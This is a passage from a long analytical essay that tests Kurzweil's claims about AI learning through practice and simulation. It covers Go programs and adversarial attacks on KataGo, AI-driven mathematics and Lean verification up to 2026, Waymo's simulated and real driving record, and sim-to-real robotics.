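AlphaGo Master had beaten top professionals 60–0 online, and AlphaGo Zero beat it 89–11. Master used nearly the same training method but started with human games and some hand-written features, so human knowledge gave it no lasting advantage. A more direct test compared AlphaGo Zero with a network of the same design trained only on human games. The human-trained network was better at predicting professionals' moves, but AlphaGo Zero was beating it within 24 hours of training.

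In the three-day run, the network trained on 700,000 batches of 2,048 positions, or about 1.4 billion positions counting repeats. Kurzweil's figure of a billion is therefore about right for Go, although nobody tested how few would have been enough.

Kurzweil's argument leaves out that AlphaGo Zero needed the exact rules during play as well as in training, to work out what would happen after each move it considered. Without this search, the network's rating fell by more than 2,000 points, making it weaker than the 2015 program (last row of the table).

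Kurzweil told his MIT audience that AlphaGo Zero passed AlphaGo "within hours" and passed the best chess programs. The chess results came from AlphaZero, a later program that applied the same method to Go, chess and shogi (Japanese chess). It overtook Stockfish, a leading chess program, after four hours of training on thousands of chips. In a 1,000-game match against Stockfish, it won 155 games, lost six and drew the rest. Kurzweil also said that AlphaGo Zero's innovation was a separate network for evaluating the board. The original AlphaGo already had one, and AlphaGo Zero merged it with the network that proposed moves.

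DeepMind's MuZero, published in 2020, learned to plan without being given the rules. It trained a network to predict the consequences of moves and searched through those predictions to choose its next move. It matched AlphaZero at Go, chess and shogi, and set records on Atari video games. A system can therefore learn its own simulator, at least for a game. MuZero still had to practise in the real game because it had no other way to check its predictions.

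### Strategies that self-play missed

In 2022 Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained a program to find weaknesses in KataGo, a free Go program built on AlphaGo Zero's method. Their program won more than 97 percent of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, although ordinary amateurs could beat it. It led KataGo to build a large ring of stones around a small group, then slowly surrounded the ring and captured it. KataGo's estimate of its own chance of winning stayed very high until almost the last moment.

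Kellin Pelrine, one of the researchers and a strong amateur player, also learned the trick and won 14 of 15 games against a KataGo program without a computer's help. KataGo had played tens of millions of games against itself, but it rarely built such rings in those games, so it had little chance to learn how dangerous they are. AlphaGo Zero had earlier shown a milder form of the problem when it learned late in training to read "ladders", long capturing sequences that people learn as beginners.

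KataGo's developers added ring positions to its training. In 2024 Tom Tseng and colleagues tested this defence and two others, and newly trained attackers defeated all three, mostly with variations on the ring. These findings qualify Kurzweil's warning that a system is only as good as its simulator. KataGo's simulator was perfect, but self-play explored only part of the game, so a program that was superhuman against normal opponents could still play incompetently against an unusual one.

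### Why mathematics is harder to practise than Go

Go and mathematics both have short rules, but AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol in 2016 and AI did not reach a comparable level in research mathematics until 2026. Other factors must therefore also affect how quickly AI progresses in a field.

One difference between Go and mathematical proof is the number of possible moves. A Go player has at most 362, including a pass, while a proof can introduce any mathematical object at any step. To show that there are infinitely many primes, Euclid supposed that a list contained all of them, multiplied them together and added 1. The new number has a prime factor that is missing from the list. The new number appears nowhere in the statement of the theorem, and a program would have to pick it out of infinitely many candidates.

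Success is also rare on hard theorems. In self-play, two equal players each win about half the time, so every game provides a lot of information about which moves are better. A weak mathematics program set a hard theorem may fail a million times in a row and learn little more from the millionth failure than from the first. DeepMind met this problem in its first project, a network that learned the video game Pong from the screen. In a Stanford conversation published by McDowell (2026), Hassabis recalled that the network lost every game 21–0 for between two and six months, and that he wondered whether he had started the company twenty years too early. Then the network won a point, and before long it was winning games. A program trying to prove a famous conjecture has no equivalent of Pong's easy early points.

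Easier theorems could serve as the early points, but someone has to choose them. A program can derive new theorems from the axioms endlessly, but nearly all will be uninteresting, such as 2,317 + 5 = 2,322. One solution is to create an opponent. In 2025 Kefan Dong and Tengyu Ma had one model invent conjectures while another tried to prove them, and rewarded the first model for conjectures that were difficult but provable. Their system proved 28.5 percent of a large collection of problems. The usual method, which retrains a model on its own successful proofs, had proved 13.2 percent.

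### Letting a proof checker decide

Mathematics does have a reliable checker. Lean is a programming language in which people write proofs so precisely that a small program, the kernel, can check every step. The axioms are short, but a theorem about prime numbers or curved surfaces relies on many definitions and earlier results. By 2025 volunteers had written about two million lines of these for Mathlib, Lean's main library, so programs could build on them instead of working from the axioms alone.

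DeepMind's AlphaGeometry, published in January 2024, avoided the shortage of human proofs in one narrow field, geometry, by generating its own. A program drew about a billion random diagrams and deduced every fact it could about each. It then picked a fact and traced which parts of the diagram its proof needed. Some parts, such as an extra point, were needed to prove the fact but not to state it. AlphaGeometry's neural network learned from these examples which constructions to add to a diagram when attempting a proof.

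For example, to prove that a triangle with two equal sides AB and AC has two equal angles, one can mark the midpoint D of the third side. The triangles ABD and ACD then have matching sides, so their angles match too. The network suggested D, and a conventional program completed the proof.

After removing duplicates, DeepMind had 100 million theorems with proofs, about nine million of which needed an added construction. AlphaGeometry solved 25 of 30 geometry problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, where an average gold medallist would have solved 25.9. Without the neural network, its conventional program solved 14. But Shiven Sinha and colleagues soon combined that program with an algebraic method from the 1970s and solved 21 of the 30 on a laptop, also without a neural network. The synthetic theorems therefore helped, but by less than the difference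 between 14 and 25.

AlphaProof, which DeepMind announced that July, applied AlphaZero's training loop to algebra and number theory. Its network suggested proof steps, a search explored them, Lean checked the results, and the network retrained on the proofs it found. To supply the problems, another model translated about a million problems from ordinary language into tens of millions of Lean statements. The translations did not have to be faithful, because even an inaccurate one is a precise statement that AlphaProof can try to prove or disprove, and Lean can check either attempt. For the hardest problems, AlphaProof generated easier variations and trained on those first, so that it had early successes to learn from.

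At the 2024 Olympiad, AlphaProof and an improved AlphaGeometry scored 28 points out of 42, one short of a gold medal. AlphaProof solved the hardest problem, which only five contestants solved completely. People had translated the problems into Lean for it, and it took up to three days on some of them, whereas contestants had two sessions of four and a half hours.

### Training on checkable answers

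Most mathematics is written in ordinary prose, which Lean cannot check. Developers found that a much simpler program, which checks only the final answer, was often enough. In 2024 OpenAI used reinforcement learning in this general way for o1, but it published few details. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model called R1 and explained its training method.

In the purest version, R1-Zero, DeepSeek started with a model trained to predict text and gave it problems with known answers. The model wrote 16 solutions to each, and a program marked a solution 1 if the final answer was right and 0 if it was wrong. (For programming problems, it ran the code on tests.) The method compares each solution with the rest of its group:

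advantage = (mark − average mark) / standard deviation of the marks

If four of the 16 solutions are right, the average score is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. A right solution has an advantage of +1.73 and a wrong one −0.58. Training makes every token of the right solutions more likely and every token of the wrong ones less likely, in proportion to these advantages, without scoring individual steps.

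If all 16 solutions are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing. A model that solves a problem once in a thousand tries will get at least one right solution in only 1.6 percent of groups of 16. At a success rate of one in four, about 99 percent of groups contain both right and wrong solutions. Developers therefore need problems close to the limit of what the model can do, whereas self-play keeps the difficulty right automatically.

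On the AIME, an American contest for strong school students, R1-Zero's success rate on a single try rose from 15.6 to 71.0 percent. Its solutions grew longer and it began to recheck its own work, although DeepSeek had not shown it examples of either. In July 2025, models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal standard at the Olympiad, writing their proofs in ordinary English within the contestants' time limits.

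### Research mathematics in 2026

In February 2026, a challenge called First Proof gave AI systems a week to solve ten questions without published answers, all drawn from mathematicians' own research. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) reported that the systems solved more than half, with varying amounts of human help.

In May an OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs among a set of points can be exactly one unit apart. The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems, and mathematicians have mixed feelings* notes that within a week people had adapted the technique to disprove another major conjecture. It also cites the mathematician Timothy Gowers's forecast in 2000 of a golden age in which computers did the routine work. He thought it would be short, because computers would revolutionise pure mathematics within a century.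 That revolution took about 25 years. By 2026 GPT-5.6 Pro had twice solved, on its first attempt, a problem on which Gowers had spent considerable time.

In September OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven problems that each carried a million-dollar prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute. Its proof shows that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds even when the outside force on the fluid is smooth. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026), the work took 88 hours and about 10,000 AI agents.

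On 6 October the company released full or partial solutions to 372 of the roughly 4,000 problems it had given to an unreleased model. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that 63 percent of the 372 were fully solved and another 27 percent were solved in special cases. The average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT's most powerful public version. The model mostly worked from a single prompt. *New Math from OpenAI* (thezvi, 2026) quotes part of its instructions: even for open problems, "the intention is that you should resolve it and present a full solution".

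The most famous result came on 20 November, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's model Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and limits how irregularly the prime numbers are spread. For example, there are about 37.6 billion primes below a trillion, and the hypothesis implies that the standard formula for estimating this count is wrong by at most about 1.1 million. This maximum error grows only slightly faster than the square root of the number below which the primes are counted. OpenAI's October release had included a weaker result, in which the maximum error grows as some larger power of that number.

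Alpöge's proof was 17 million lines of Lean. Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes how volunteers confirmed it in a day. Dozens of people compiled the code. Two independent tools established that it proved exactly the statement of the hypothesis that specialists had already vetted for Mathlib. Several checkers, written in different programming languages, then accepted the proof. Two of these come with their own formal proofs that they cannot accept a false one. Others soon shortened the code to 300,000 lines, and then to 76,000, according to Defector's *If AI Can Kill Math, Can It Kill Something More Important?*

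The volunteers could be sure the proof was correct before anyone fully understood it. Alpöge said he had not yet mastered the mathematics around it. According to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), he had worked with Claude for months but wrote that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line".

*Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) gives the broadest measure, ranking open problems by how often papers mention them. Of the top 100, 32 were resolved in the six months before December 2026, more than in all the years from 1992 to 2025, when the record for a single year was four. The count includes problems that people solved with heavy help from AI, and papers may mention a problem often because it is famous rather than important. Neither caveat comes close to explaining such a large increase.

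A minority of the results were counterexamples, which a program might find by trying many cases. Counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results among djbinder's top 300 problems, compared with a quarter of human results over the previous decade. In OpenAI's October release, Leech and colleagues counted 78 counterexamples out of 372, or 21 percent.

### What a checker cannot decide

Lean guarantees that a proof establishes the statement it was given, but not that the statement matches what its author meant. In late November an engineering student in France launched Left to Solve, a website where volunteers' AI agents work on open problems. Within days it reported 2,616 solutions. Tom's Guide's *AI agents reportedly solved more than 2,600 math problems in a weekend* notes that some of these were valid proofs of questions mistranslated into Lean. AlphaProof showed that a faulty translation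 is harmless in training, but a mathematician who wants an answer to the original question needs a correct one, so the volunteers who verified Alpöge's proof took great care over the statement.

Many results also had no formal proof. According to Leech and colleagues, 42 percent of OpenAI's October results came with a complete formal proof, while Hindustan Times counted 127 problems, or 34 percent. OpenAI withdrew three papers, all from a group of results without Lean proofs, and repaired 14 others.

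### Practice or human text?

Practice alone was enough in Go, but its contribution to the results in mathematics is much harder to judge, because every system involved had first learned from human writing.

David Silver, who led the AlphaGo project, and Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, argued in their 2025 essay "Welcome to the Era of Experience" that training on human data was approaching its limits. They expected most further progress to come from agents learning from their own actions and the results. One of their main examples was AlphaProof, which started with about 100,000 formal proofs written by people and then generated a hundred million more, although these counts do not show whether the human or the generated proofs mattered more.

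Yang Yue and colleagues at Tsinghua University published the best-known evidence against this view in the same month. They compared models before and after training on problems with checkable answers, giving each model many tries at every problem, in some tests 256 or more. The trained models did better with one try, but the original models caught up as the number of tries grew, and then solved more problems. Yue's team concluded that training had made the models more likely to use solutions they could already produce, but had not taught them new ones.

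The arithmetic of repeated tries shows how this can happen. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each try, it succeeds at least once in k tries with probability 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. Suppose training makes a model much more reliable on problem A, but at the cost of an unusual approach that sometimes solved problem B:

| | A, one try | B, one try | Average, one try | Average, 256 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
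| Before training | 30% | 2% | 16% | 99.7% |
| After training | 90% | 0% | 45% | 50% |

Other experiments suggested that much of the ability was already in the original model. Rulin Shao and colleagues rewarded a Qwen mathematics model's answers at random, and its score on a standard test still rose by 21 percentage points. Rewarding correct answers raised it by 29. Random rewards carry no information about mathematics, so the training must have strengthened habits the model already had. Random rewards did little for models from other families, and later work found that Qwen had probably seen many of the test problems before, so it is risky to generalise from this result. DeepSeek's figures are stronger evidence. A smaller model with 32 billion weights solved 47 percent of AIME problems when DeepSeek trained it by practice alone, and 73 percent when DeepSeek instead trained it on solutions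 written by R1. This suggests that the benefit of practice depends heavily on the model's existing abilities.

One reply to Yue is that counting final answers exaggerates what the original models could do. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a model guessing at random would get 23 percent of problems right at least once in 256 tries. Xumeng Wen and colleagues counted a solution only if its reasoning was also correct, and found that the trained models stayed ahead of the originals even with many tries. Another reply is that Yue's models had not practised for long enough. Mingjie Liu and colleagues at Nvidia trained a small model for more than 2,000 steps on a wide range of tasks, and it solved some logic puzzles that the original model never solved, however many tries it had.

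A more basic reply is that making good steps more likely can be enough to produce something new. AlphaGo Zero's random starting network could in principle have produced every game it later played, since it gave every legal move some probability. Small gains at each step also compound. In a proof of 100 steps, raising the success rate per step from 90 to 99 percent raises the chance of completing the proof from about one in 38,000 to more than one in three. "Sharpening" is an accurate name for this, but it can put a proof within practical reach that would otherwise never be found. Yue's tests used problems that the original models could solve within a few hundred tries, so they provide little evidence about long proofs.

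The results of 2026 count against the strongest version of the view that models only repeat human text, because no text contained a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. They do not show that practice was the main cause. OpenAI's loss figures suggest that practice and text prediction both mattered. Practice improved its models while text prediction stalled, but groundbreaking mathematics came only after text prediction had improved too. People also contributed in less obvious ways, by posing the 4,000 problems and writing Mathlib. Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out* reports that after OpenAI solved Navier–Stokes, an academic working with an Anthropic researcher suggested that OpenAI's model might have drawn on his unpublished work, which OpenAI denies.

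An AlphaGo Zero for mathematics, starting from the axioms with no human text, would settle the question. Gabriel Poesia and colleagues built a small one, Minimo, in 2024. It invented its own conjectures in logic, arithmetic and group theory and learned to prove harder ones over time, but it remained at the level of textbook exercises. Nobody has published a version that reaches research mathematics. The companies with enough computing power have little reason to try, since starting with text works so well.

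Kurzweil was therefore right that practice with checkable results could make a system better than the best people at mathematics as well as games, but wrong to treat mathematics like Go, in which a system can learn from a short set of rules instead of from what people have written. Checking may still be more important to his argument than the short rules. Defector contrasts mathematics with physics, where an OpenAI researcher used 400 million tokens without producing a realistic quantum theory of gravity. One failure on such a hard problem proves little, but a physicist with two consistent theories still needs an experiment to choose between them, and no program can run that experiment using only a page of rules.

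## Simulated practice for cars and robots, 2016–2026

Kurzweil thought a driving simulator needed data from real driving first, because no short set of rules describes traffic. In his view, Waymo's first 3.5 million real miles had produced a simulator good enough to supply the next billion miles, all simulated.

### Why real miles are not enough

In 2013 Americans had 1.09 traffic deaths for every 100 million miles they drove. Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for RAND, worked out how far a fleet of driverless cars would have to go without a death to show that it was no worse. If F is the chance of a death in any one mile, the chance of driving n miles without one is (1 − F)ⁿ. The fleet needs a clean record so long that cars with the human death rate would have had only a 5 percent chance of achieving it:

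(1 − F)ⁿ = 0.05, so n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − F)

With F = 0.0000000109, this is −2.996 divided by −0.0000000109, or about 275 million miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

A fleet needs the fewest miles if it has no deaths. Measuring its death rate to within 20 percent would take about 96 deaths, because the margin of error on a count of 96 is 1.96/√96, or 0.2. At the death rate of human drivers, the fleet would have to drive 8.8 billion miles, which would take the same hundred cars 400 years. Google's test cars had driven 1.3 million miles by the end of 2015. Injuries are easier to study because they are about seventy times as common as deaths. By the clean-record formula, a fleet with no injuries would need less than 4 million miles.

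The calculation also assumes that the car never changes, but developers keep updating the software, and each update weakens the evidence from earlier miles. One contributor to *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a discussion on a mailing list for safety engineers, objects that nobody puts a car on the road without good reason to think it safe, and would rather ask how much the driving adds to that earlier confidence. This question is more realistic, and simulators are one of the main sources of the earlier confidence.

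### Turning a recording into a simulator

A test car records what its cameras and lidar (a laser range-finder) detect, and software converts the recording into a list of objects with positions and speeds, updated several times a second. Engineers can then replay the drive with new software driving the car. A simple replay is realistic only while the new software drives as the old software did. If the new software brakes a second earlier, the recorded car behind does not react and passes through the simulated car. The simulator therefore needs models of how other road users respond, which engineers train on the behavior of real people in the recordings.

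Engineers can then alter the scene. If a cyclist once cut in front of the car, for example, they can combine five speeds for the cyclist, five starting positions and four speeds for the car to make 100 versions of the event. The simulator easily detects collisions, but it is a much poorer test of whether the car behaved sensibly in the versions without one.

Waymo's researchers have published some evidence that this kind of practice helps. In 2018 Mayank Bansal and colleagues found that imitating 30 million recorded examples was not enough to teach a network to drive reliably. The network did better when they added artificial swerves and collisions, much as Pomerleau had shifted his van's camera images. In 2022 Yiren Lu and colleagues combined imitation with trial and error in a simulator, and failures in the hardest scenes fell by 38 percent. But they measured those failures in simulation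 too, so the result may not carry over fully to the road.

Simulators can recreate crashes too. In 2021 a Waymo team rebuilt 72 fatal crashes from ten years of traffic around Chandler, Arizona, and replaced the drivers with its software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had caused it, and 82 percent when it replaced the other driver.

Reconstructions break down when the simulated car strays far from the recorded route, because no camera recorded what was there. A learned world model, a neural network that generates the scene as the car moves through it, can fill in the missing parts. Waymo (2026) announced one in February, adapted from Genie 3, a Google DeepMind model trained on an enormous collection of videos. Waymo trained it further to produce lidar readings that match the images. Engineers can change the car's route, rearrange the other road users or type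 a request for snow. They can also convert ordinary dashcam footage into an estimate of what a Waymo's sensors would have recorded.

This differs from Kurzweil's method because much of what the model learned came from other people's videos, not from Waymo's own driving. The model has generated scenes of a tornado, an elephant in the road and a flooded cul-de-sac with furniture floating in it. Such scenes are hard to check because engineers have few real examples to compare them with, whereas they can compare a simulated left turn with thousands of recorded ones.

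### Waymo's real and simulated miles

Kurzweil's figures were slightly out of date when he gave them in January 2018. According to TechYes' *Waymo self driving cars 8 million miles testing*, Waymo went from 4 million to 8 million road miles in just eight months, by July 2018, so it had passed 4 million around November 2017. By that July, its 25,000 virtual cars were covering about 8 million miles a day, as many as its real cars had ever driven. Waymo (2023) reported its first million miles without a human driver, in cars that were either empty or carrying passengers.

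| Date | Real miles | Simulated miles |
|---|---|---|
| January 2018 (Kurzweil) | 3.5 million | 1 billion |
| July 2018 | 8 million | 5 billion |
| February 2023 | Tens of millions, 1 million of them driverless | Tens of billions |
| February 2026 | Nearly 200 million driverless | "Billions" |
| June 2026 | Over 270 million driverless | Not given |

By July 2018 there were 625 simulated miles for every real one, more than twice the ratio in Kurzweil's figures. The company's statements since then have been too vague to calculate an exact ratio, but its driverless miles grew about 270-fold between early 2023 and mid-2026, and its simulated miles are unlikely to have grown as fast. Total mileage is a poor measure of a simulator because a thousand miles with cyclists cutting in are more useful than a million miles of empty road.

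### What the driverless miles show

In September 2026, Waymo published an analysis of the 270 million miles, which covered five metropolitan areas. Its cars had 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance, a reduction of 82 percent. That works out to about 185 crashes, compared with about 1,026 expected for human drivers. The chance error on a count of 185 is about 14, so luck cannot explain the difference. There were 95 percent fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths.

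Waymo calculated the human benchmark itself, but outside researchers have reached a similar conclusion. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), from an insurer-funded research institute, found 68 percent fewer crashes of the kind people normally report to the police, though it still relied on Waymo's mileage figures. Raw crash counts mean little without knowing how far each company's cars drove. For example, Land Line's *California to Waymo* (2026) notes that Waymos were in 536 of the 572 crashes involving autonomous vehicles that California recorded in 2026 up to 19 November.

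The 270 million miles are almost exactly the distance that Kalra and Paddock required, but their test allowed no deaths. By the end of 2025, at least two people had died in crashes involving a Waymo, one in San Francisco and one in Tempe, Arizona. In both crashes, another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind. The human rate counts every death regardless of blame, so a fleet with two deaths needs about 580 million miles to pass the same test. Although the record is very good evidence about injuries, it is therefore still inconclusive about deaths.

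Nobody has published a comparison of Waymo's software with and without simulated practice, so it is unclear how much of the credit belongs to simulation. Lidar, detailed maps, a careful choice of roads, and remote staff who can give the cars advice on request also helped.

### Closed lanes, floods and dark traffic lights

Waymo began carrying passengers on California freeways without a driver in November 2025. In May 2026 it paused freeway rides because cars had driven into construction zones, then recalled about 3,800 vehicles in June and returned to freeways in July (Engadget, *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides after California DMV says the robotaxis*, 2026). On 5 November 2026, three of its cars entered a construction zone near Burlingame. The next day another tried to get past highway patrol cars that were deliberately slowing traffic. California banned the company's driverless cars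 from its freeways on 11 November, and Waymo then stopped freeway rides everywhere (Kelety, *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*, 2026).

None of this involved a collision or an injury, so the injury statistics don't include it. The low injury rate mainly reflects how well the cars handle common hazards on city streets.

The repeated failure is a bigger problem for Kurzweil's argument than the original one. Road works are much more common than tornadoes, and by July Waymo had real examples of the mistake, a simulator in which to vary them, and a fix, but the same kind of mistake happened again four months later. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that the company issued another recall and was still working on the remedy. The recall affected all 4,488 of its vehicles, according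 to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). Waymo had a similar problem with school buses. It recalled about 3,000 cars in December 2025 for passing stopped buses, but most of the violations that federal investigators are examining came after the software update.

A likely reason is that a simulator varies only what its engineers think to vary. A situation that comes up once in ten million miles would have come up about 27 times in Waymo's 270 million. Engineers can turn those 27 cases into 2,700 simulated ones, but if every original had orange cones, the car may never learn about a closure marked with flares. Waymo has not published the cause of the freeway errors, so this explanation is a guess.

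Floods are another example. In May 2026, three months after presenting its simulated flood, Waymo paused service in Georgia and Texas because its cars were entering flooded streets, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. Waymo may not yet have used the new world model much in training. Even so, generating a picture of a flood is easier than teaching a car to recognise deep water from a distance.

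Waymo's cars could already treat a dead traffic light as a four-way stop when San Francisco lost power in December 2025, and they crossed more than 7,000 dead lights that day. But they sometimes sent remote staff requests for confirmation, and so many arrived at once that the staff fell behind and stationary cars blocked junctions. Practice with a single car could not have revealed this problem, because engineers would have had to simulate the whole fleet and the staff handling its requests.

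### How forecasts of driverless cars turned out

In 1987 the German engineer Ernst Dickmanns reported at a conference that a van had driven itself at 90 kilometres an hour on an autobahn. Rodney Brooks, who was there, has since argued that people misjudge driverless cars by extrapolating from ordinary driving like this, when unusual cases are what delay a service. His 2019 post *AGI Has Been Delayed* reviewed some forecasts by Elon Musk of Tesla and added one of Brooks's own. Brooks had already published a long list of dated predictions on 1 January 2018, which he grades every New Year's Day.

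| Forecaster | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Musk, 2015 | Completely autonomous Teslas by 2017 | Wrong |
| Musk, 2016 | A Tesla drives itself from Los Angeles to New York by 2017 | Wrong |
| Musk, 2017 | People can safely sleep in their Teslas in about two years | Wrong |
| Musk, 2019 | A million cars that need no attention from a driver by 2020 | Wrong |
| Brooks, 2019 | No Tesla taxis without a safety driver at the end of 2020 | Right |
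| Brooks, 2018 | No driverless taxis with free choice of pick-up and drop-off before 2032 | About eight years too late |
| Brooks, 2018 | No driverless taxis, even with fixed pick-up and drop-off points, in 50 of the 100 largest US cities before 2028 | Open |

Like Musk, other executives were too optimistic. *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (Brooks, 2026) includes a chart of twenty predictions that car and technology executives had made by 2017. Eighteen had fallen due, and by Brooks's count none had come true, even late.

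Chris Urmson, who once led Google's driverless-car project, had hoped that his son would not need a licence by 2020. His 2019 forecast held up better. He expected small deployments within five years and a gradual spread over the next thirty to fifty. Brooks quoted only the thirty-to-fifty-year forecast, as a sign that progress would be slow, and a reader pointed out the five-year forecast in the comments. Small services existed by 2024, but Urmson had also spoken of tens of thousands of vehicles within those five years, and Waymo still had fewer than 5,000 in late 2026.

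Brooks concedes that Waymo's San Francisco service looks like what he forecast for 2032 and arrived eight years early. He doesn't count the forecast as a simple miss, because people expected a car that needed no human help and Waymo's cars call remote staff, every few miles by his unsourced estimate. His objection is reasonable for judging the technology and the economics of a taxi company, but from a passenger's point of view the forecast was wrong. Brooks's own complaints about the service are that it chooses the pick-up spots and often doesn't stop right at his house.

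His usual wording, "no earlier than" a given year, also favours him, because such a forecast is still correct if the event happens much later. He predicted that electric cars would not reach 30 percent of US sales before 2027. Their share in 2025 was under 9 percent, so he will be right, although he now calls that forecast far too optimistic.

His most recent short-term estimate was too low. In January 2026 he expected Waymo to reach ten cities during the year, and by mid-November it was operating in at least fourteen metropolitan areas. Waymo would still have to expand unusually fast in 2027 to reach fifty of the largest cities before 2028. For trucks, the developer Aurora has announced plans for 30,000 driverless vehicles on American highways by 2030, according to Land Line, a target that will be easy to check.

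### How much a simulator's errors can cost

Kurzweil told his MIT audience that Waymo's simulator was "really quite realistic". In 1998, Michael Kearns and Satinder Singh published a result, now known as the simulation lemma, that gives a way to assess how realistic a simulator needs to be.

Suppose a task takes T steps and each step earns between 0 and 1 point. The simulator awards points correctly, but at each step it has a probability of up to δ of sending the robot somewhere the real world would not. By step t, the simulated run and the real one have separated with probability at most (t − 1)δ. Adding this up over all the steps, the simulator's estimate of the total score for any policy (a rule for choosing actions) is wrong by at most

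δ × T(T − 1) / 2

Training selects the policy that scores best in the simulator. That policy's score may be too high by this amount, and the score of the policy that is best in reality may be too low by the same amount, so the chosen policy can fall short of the best by at most twice as much, δT(T − 1).

With a one-in-a-thousand chance of error at each step, the loss is at most 9.9 points out of 100 on a 100-step task and at most 39.8 out of 200 on a 200-step task. Doubling the length doubles the share of the score at risk, because an early mistake can spoil every later step.

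A simulator's estimate of a driverless car's chance of crashing over T decisions can be off by at most Tδ. A car that makes ten decisions a second at 25 miles an hour makes 1,440 in a mile. Guaranteeing an estimate to within one crash per million miles would require δ to be below one in 1.4 billion. Nobody could show that a traffic simulator is that accurate, so engineers still need real miles even after they have used them to build a good simulator.

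The lemma describes the worst case, in which every error does damage and nothing corrects it. A robot hand can tighten its grip when it senses a cube slipping, so policies often work even when trained in much cruder simulators than the formula suggests they need. But training can also increase the harm from a simulator's errors, because a learning system tries millions of actions and keeps those that score well, including any that do so only because of a bug.

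### Randomising the simulator

One way to narrow the sim-to-real gap is to train in many simulators that are inaccurate in different ways. A car at 25 miles an hour needs about 8 metres to stop on a dry road, and about 16 on a slippery road with half the grip. A network trained only on dry roads may learn to brake 9 metres from a dog, and will hit it on the slippery road. If the simulator changes the grip for every run, the network has to brake earlier or estimate how slippery the road is. However, it may then drive too cautiously on dry roads, and it needs much more practice.

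In 2018 OpenAI tested the idea on a five-fingered robot hand. The hand learned to turn a block to a requested position in simulators that randomised friction, weights, delays and lighting. The real hand then managed a median of 13 turns in a row before dropping the block or getting stuck. After training without randomisation, the median was zero. Randomisation raised the practice needed from about three simulated years to about a hundred.

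The next year the team switched to a Rubik's Cube, and had the program automatically widen the range of conditions whenever the hand could handle the current ones. *Simulation Substitutes for Data* reports that after the equivalent of 13,000 years of practice, the hand solved the cube in 60 percent of attempts when it needed 15 or fewer twists, and in 20 percent when it needed more. A conventional program worked out which twists to make. The hand also coped with conditions absent from its training, such as wearing a rubber glove or having a stuffed giraffe nudge the cube.

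This is good evidence against Kurzweil's claim that what a system learns will only be as good as the simulator. The skill transferred even though none of the hand's simulators was accurate. But a hand that fails two times in five on the easier version is not yet reliable enough to be useful, and the amount of practice was far out of proportion to the task.

OpenAI closed its robotics team in October 2020, and the news came out the following July. Wojciech Zaremba, a co-founder who had led the team, said that the company made enormous progress wherever it had plenty of data, and that a lack of data had held robotics back. Although the team had 13,000 years of simulated experience, he evidently did not regard it as a substitute for real experience. OpenAI had released GPT-3 shortly before the closure, and text was far more plentiful than robotics data. By 2025 the company was hiring roboticists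 again.

### Robots in 2025 and 2026

Simulation has worked best for robots that move around without handling many objects, because air and contact with the ground are much easier to simulate than fingers folding a shirt. In 2021 researchers in Zurich and at Nvidia simulated thousands of copies of a four-legged robot at once and taught it to walk on flat ground in under four minutes. A racing drone from Zurich came closest to the method Kurzweil described. Its developers used a small amount of real flight data to correct their simulator, trained the drone in it, and in 2023 reported that the drone had won 15 of 25 races against three human champions.

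To train robot hands, many developers have gone back to human demonstrations. An operator steers the robot's arms by remote control, and a network learns to imitate the recordings. The start-up Physical Intelligence trained its first general model in 2024 on about 10,000 hours of robot data. In November 2025 the start-up Generalist reported 270,000 hours. OpenAI's hand had practised in simulation for about 420 times as long as that, so developers evidently think an hour of real handling is worth much more than a simulated one.

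Some developers combine simulated and real data. Nvidia announced in March 2025 that it had generated the equivalent of 6,500 hours of demonstrations in 11 hours of computing, and that adding them to real data improved its humanoid robot model by 40 percent over real data alone. Robotics researchers also use learned world models. In December 2025 a Google DeepMind team used a video-generating model to predict which of eight versions of a robot's software would do best, and the predictions agreed well with the results of more than 1,600 real trials. A less accurate simulator is enough for choosing between versions than for training one from scratch, because an error that affects all the versions equally doesn't change their ranking.

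Brooks, whose earlier company sold thousands of upper-body humanoid robots to factories, doubts that any of this will do much for human-shaped robots. He thinks developers are collecting the wrong data, mostly pictures of hands at work, when much of human skill depends on touch. In his January 2026 scorecard, he complained that the grasping in companies' videos is painfully slow and that their plans for home robots rely on a remote operator.

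He predicts that the dexterity of robots in actual use will remain "pathetic compared to human hands" beyond 2036. There is no agreed measure of "pathetic", so people may disagree about whether he was right. He also cites a humanoid company's chief executive who expects the robots to be in 10 percent of American households by 2030, a forecast anyone will be able to check.

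## Simulating biology and medicine, 2018–2026

Kurzweil ranked biology last because its simulators were poor, but some of his boldest forecasts with specific dates are about biology. He expects simulated patients to replace human volunteers in clinical trials, and medicine to begin outpacing ageing soon afterwards.

### How the medical forecasts moved

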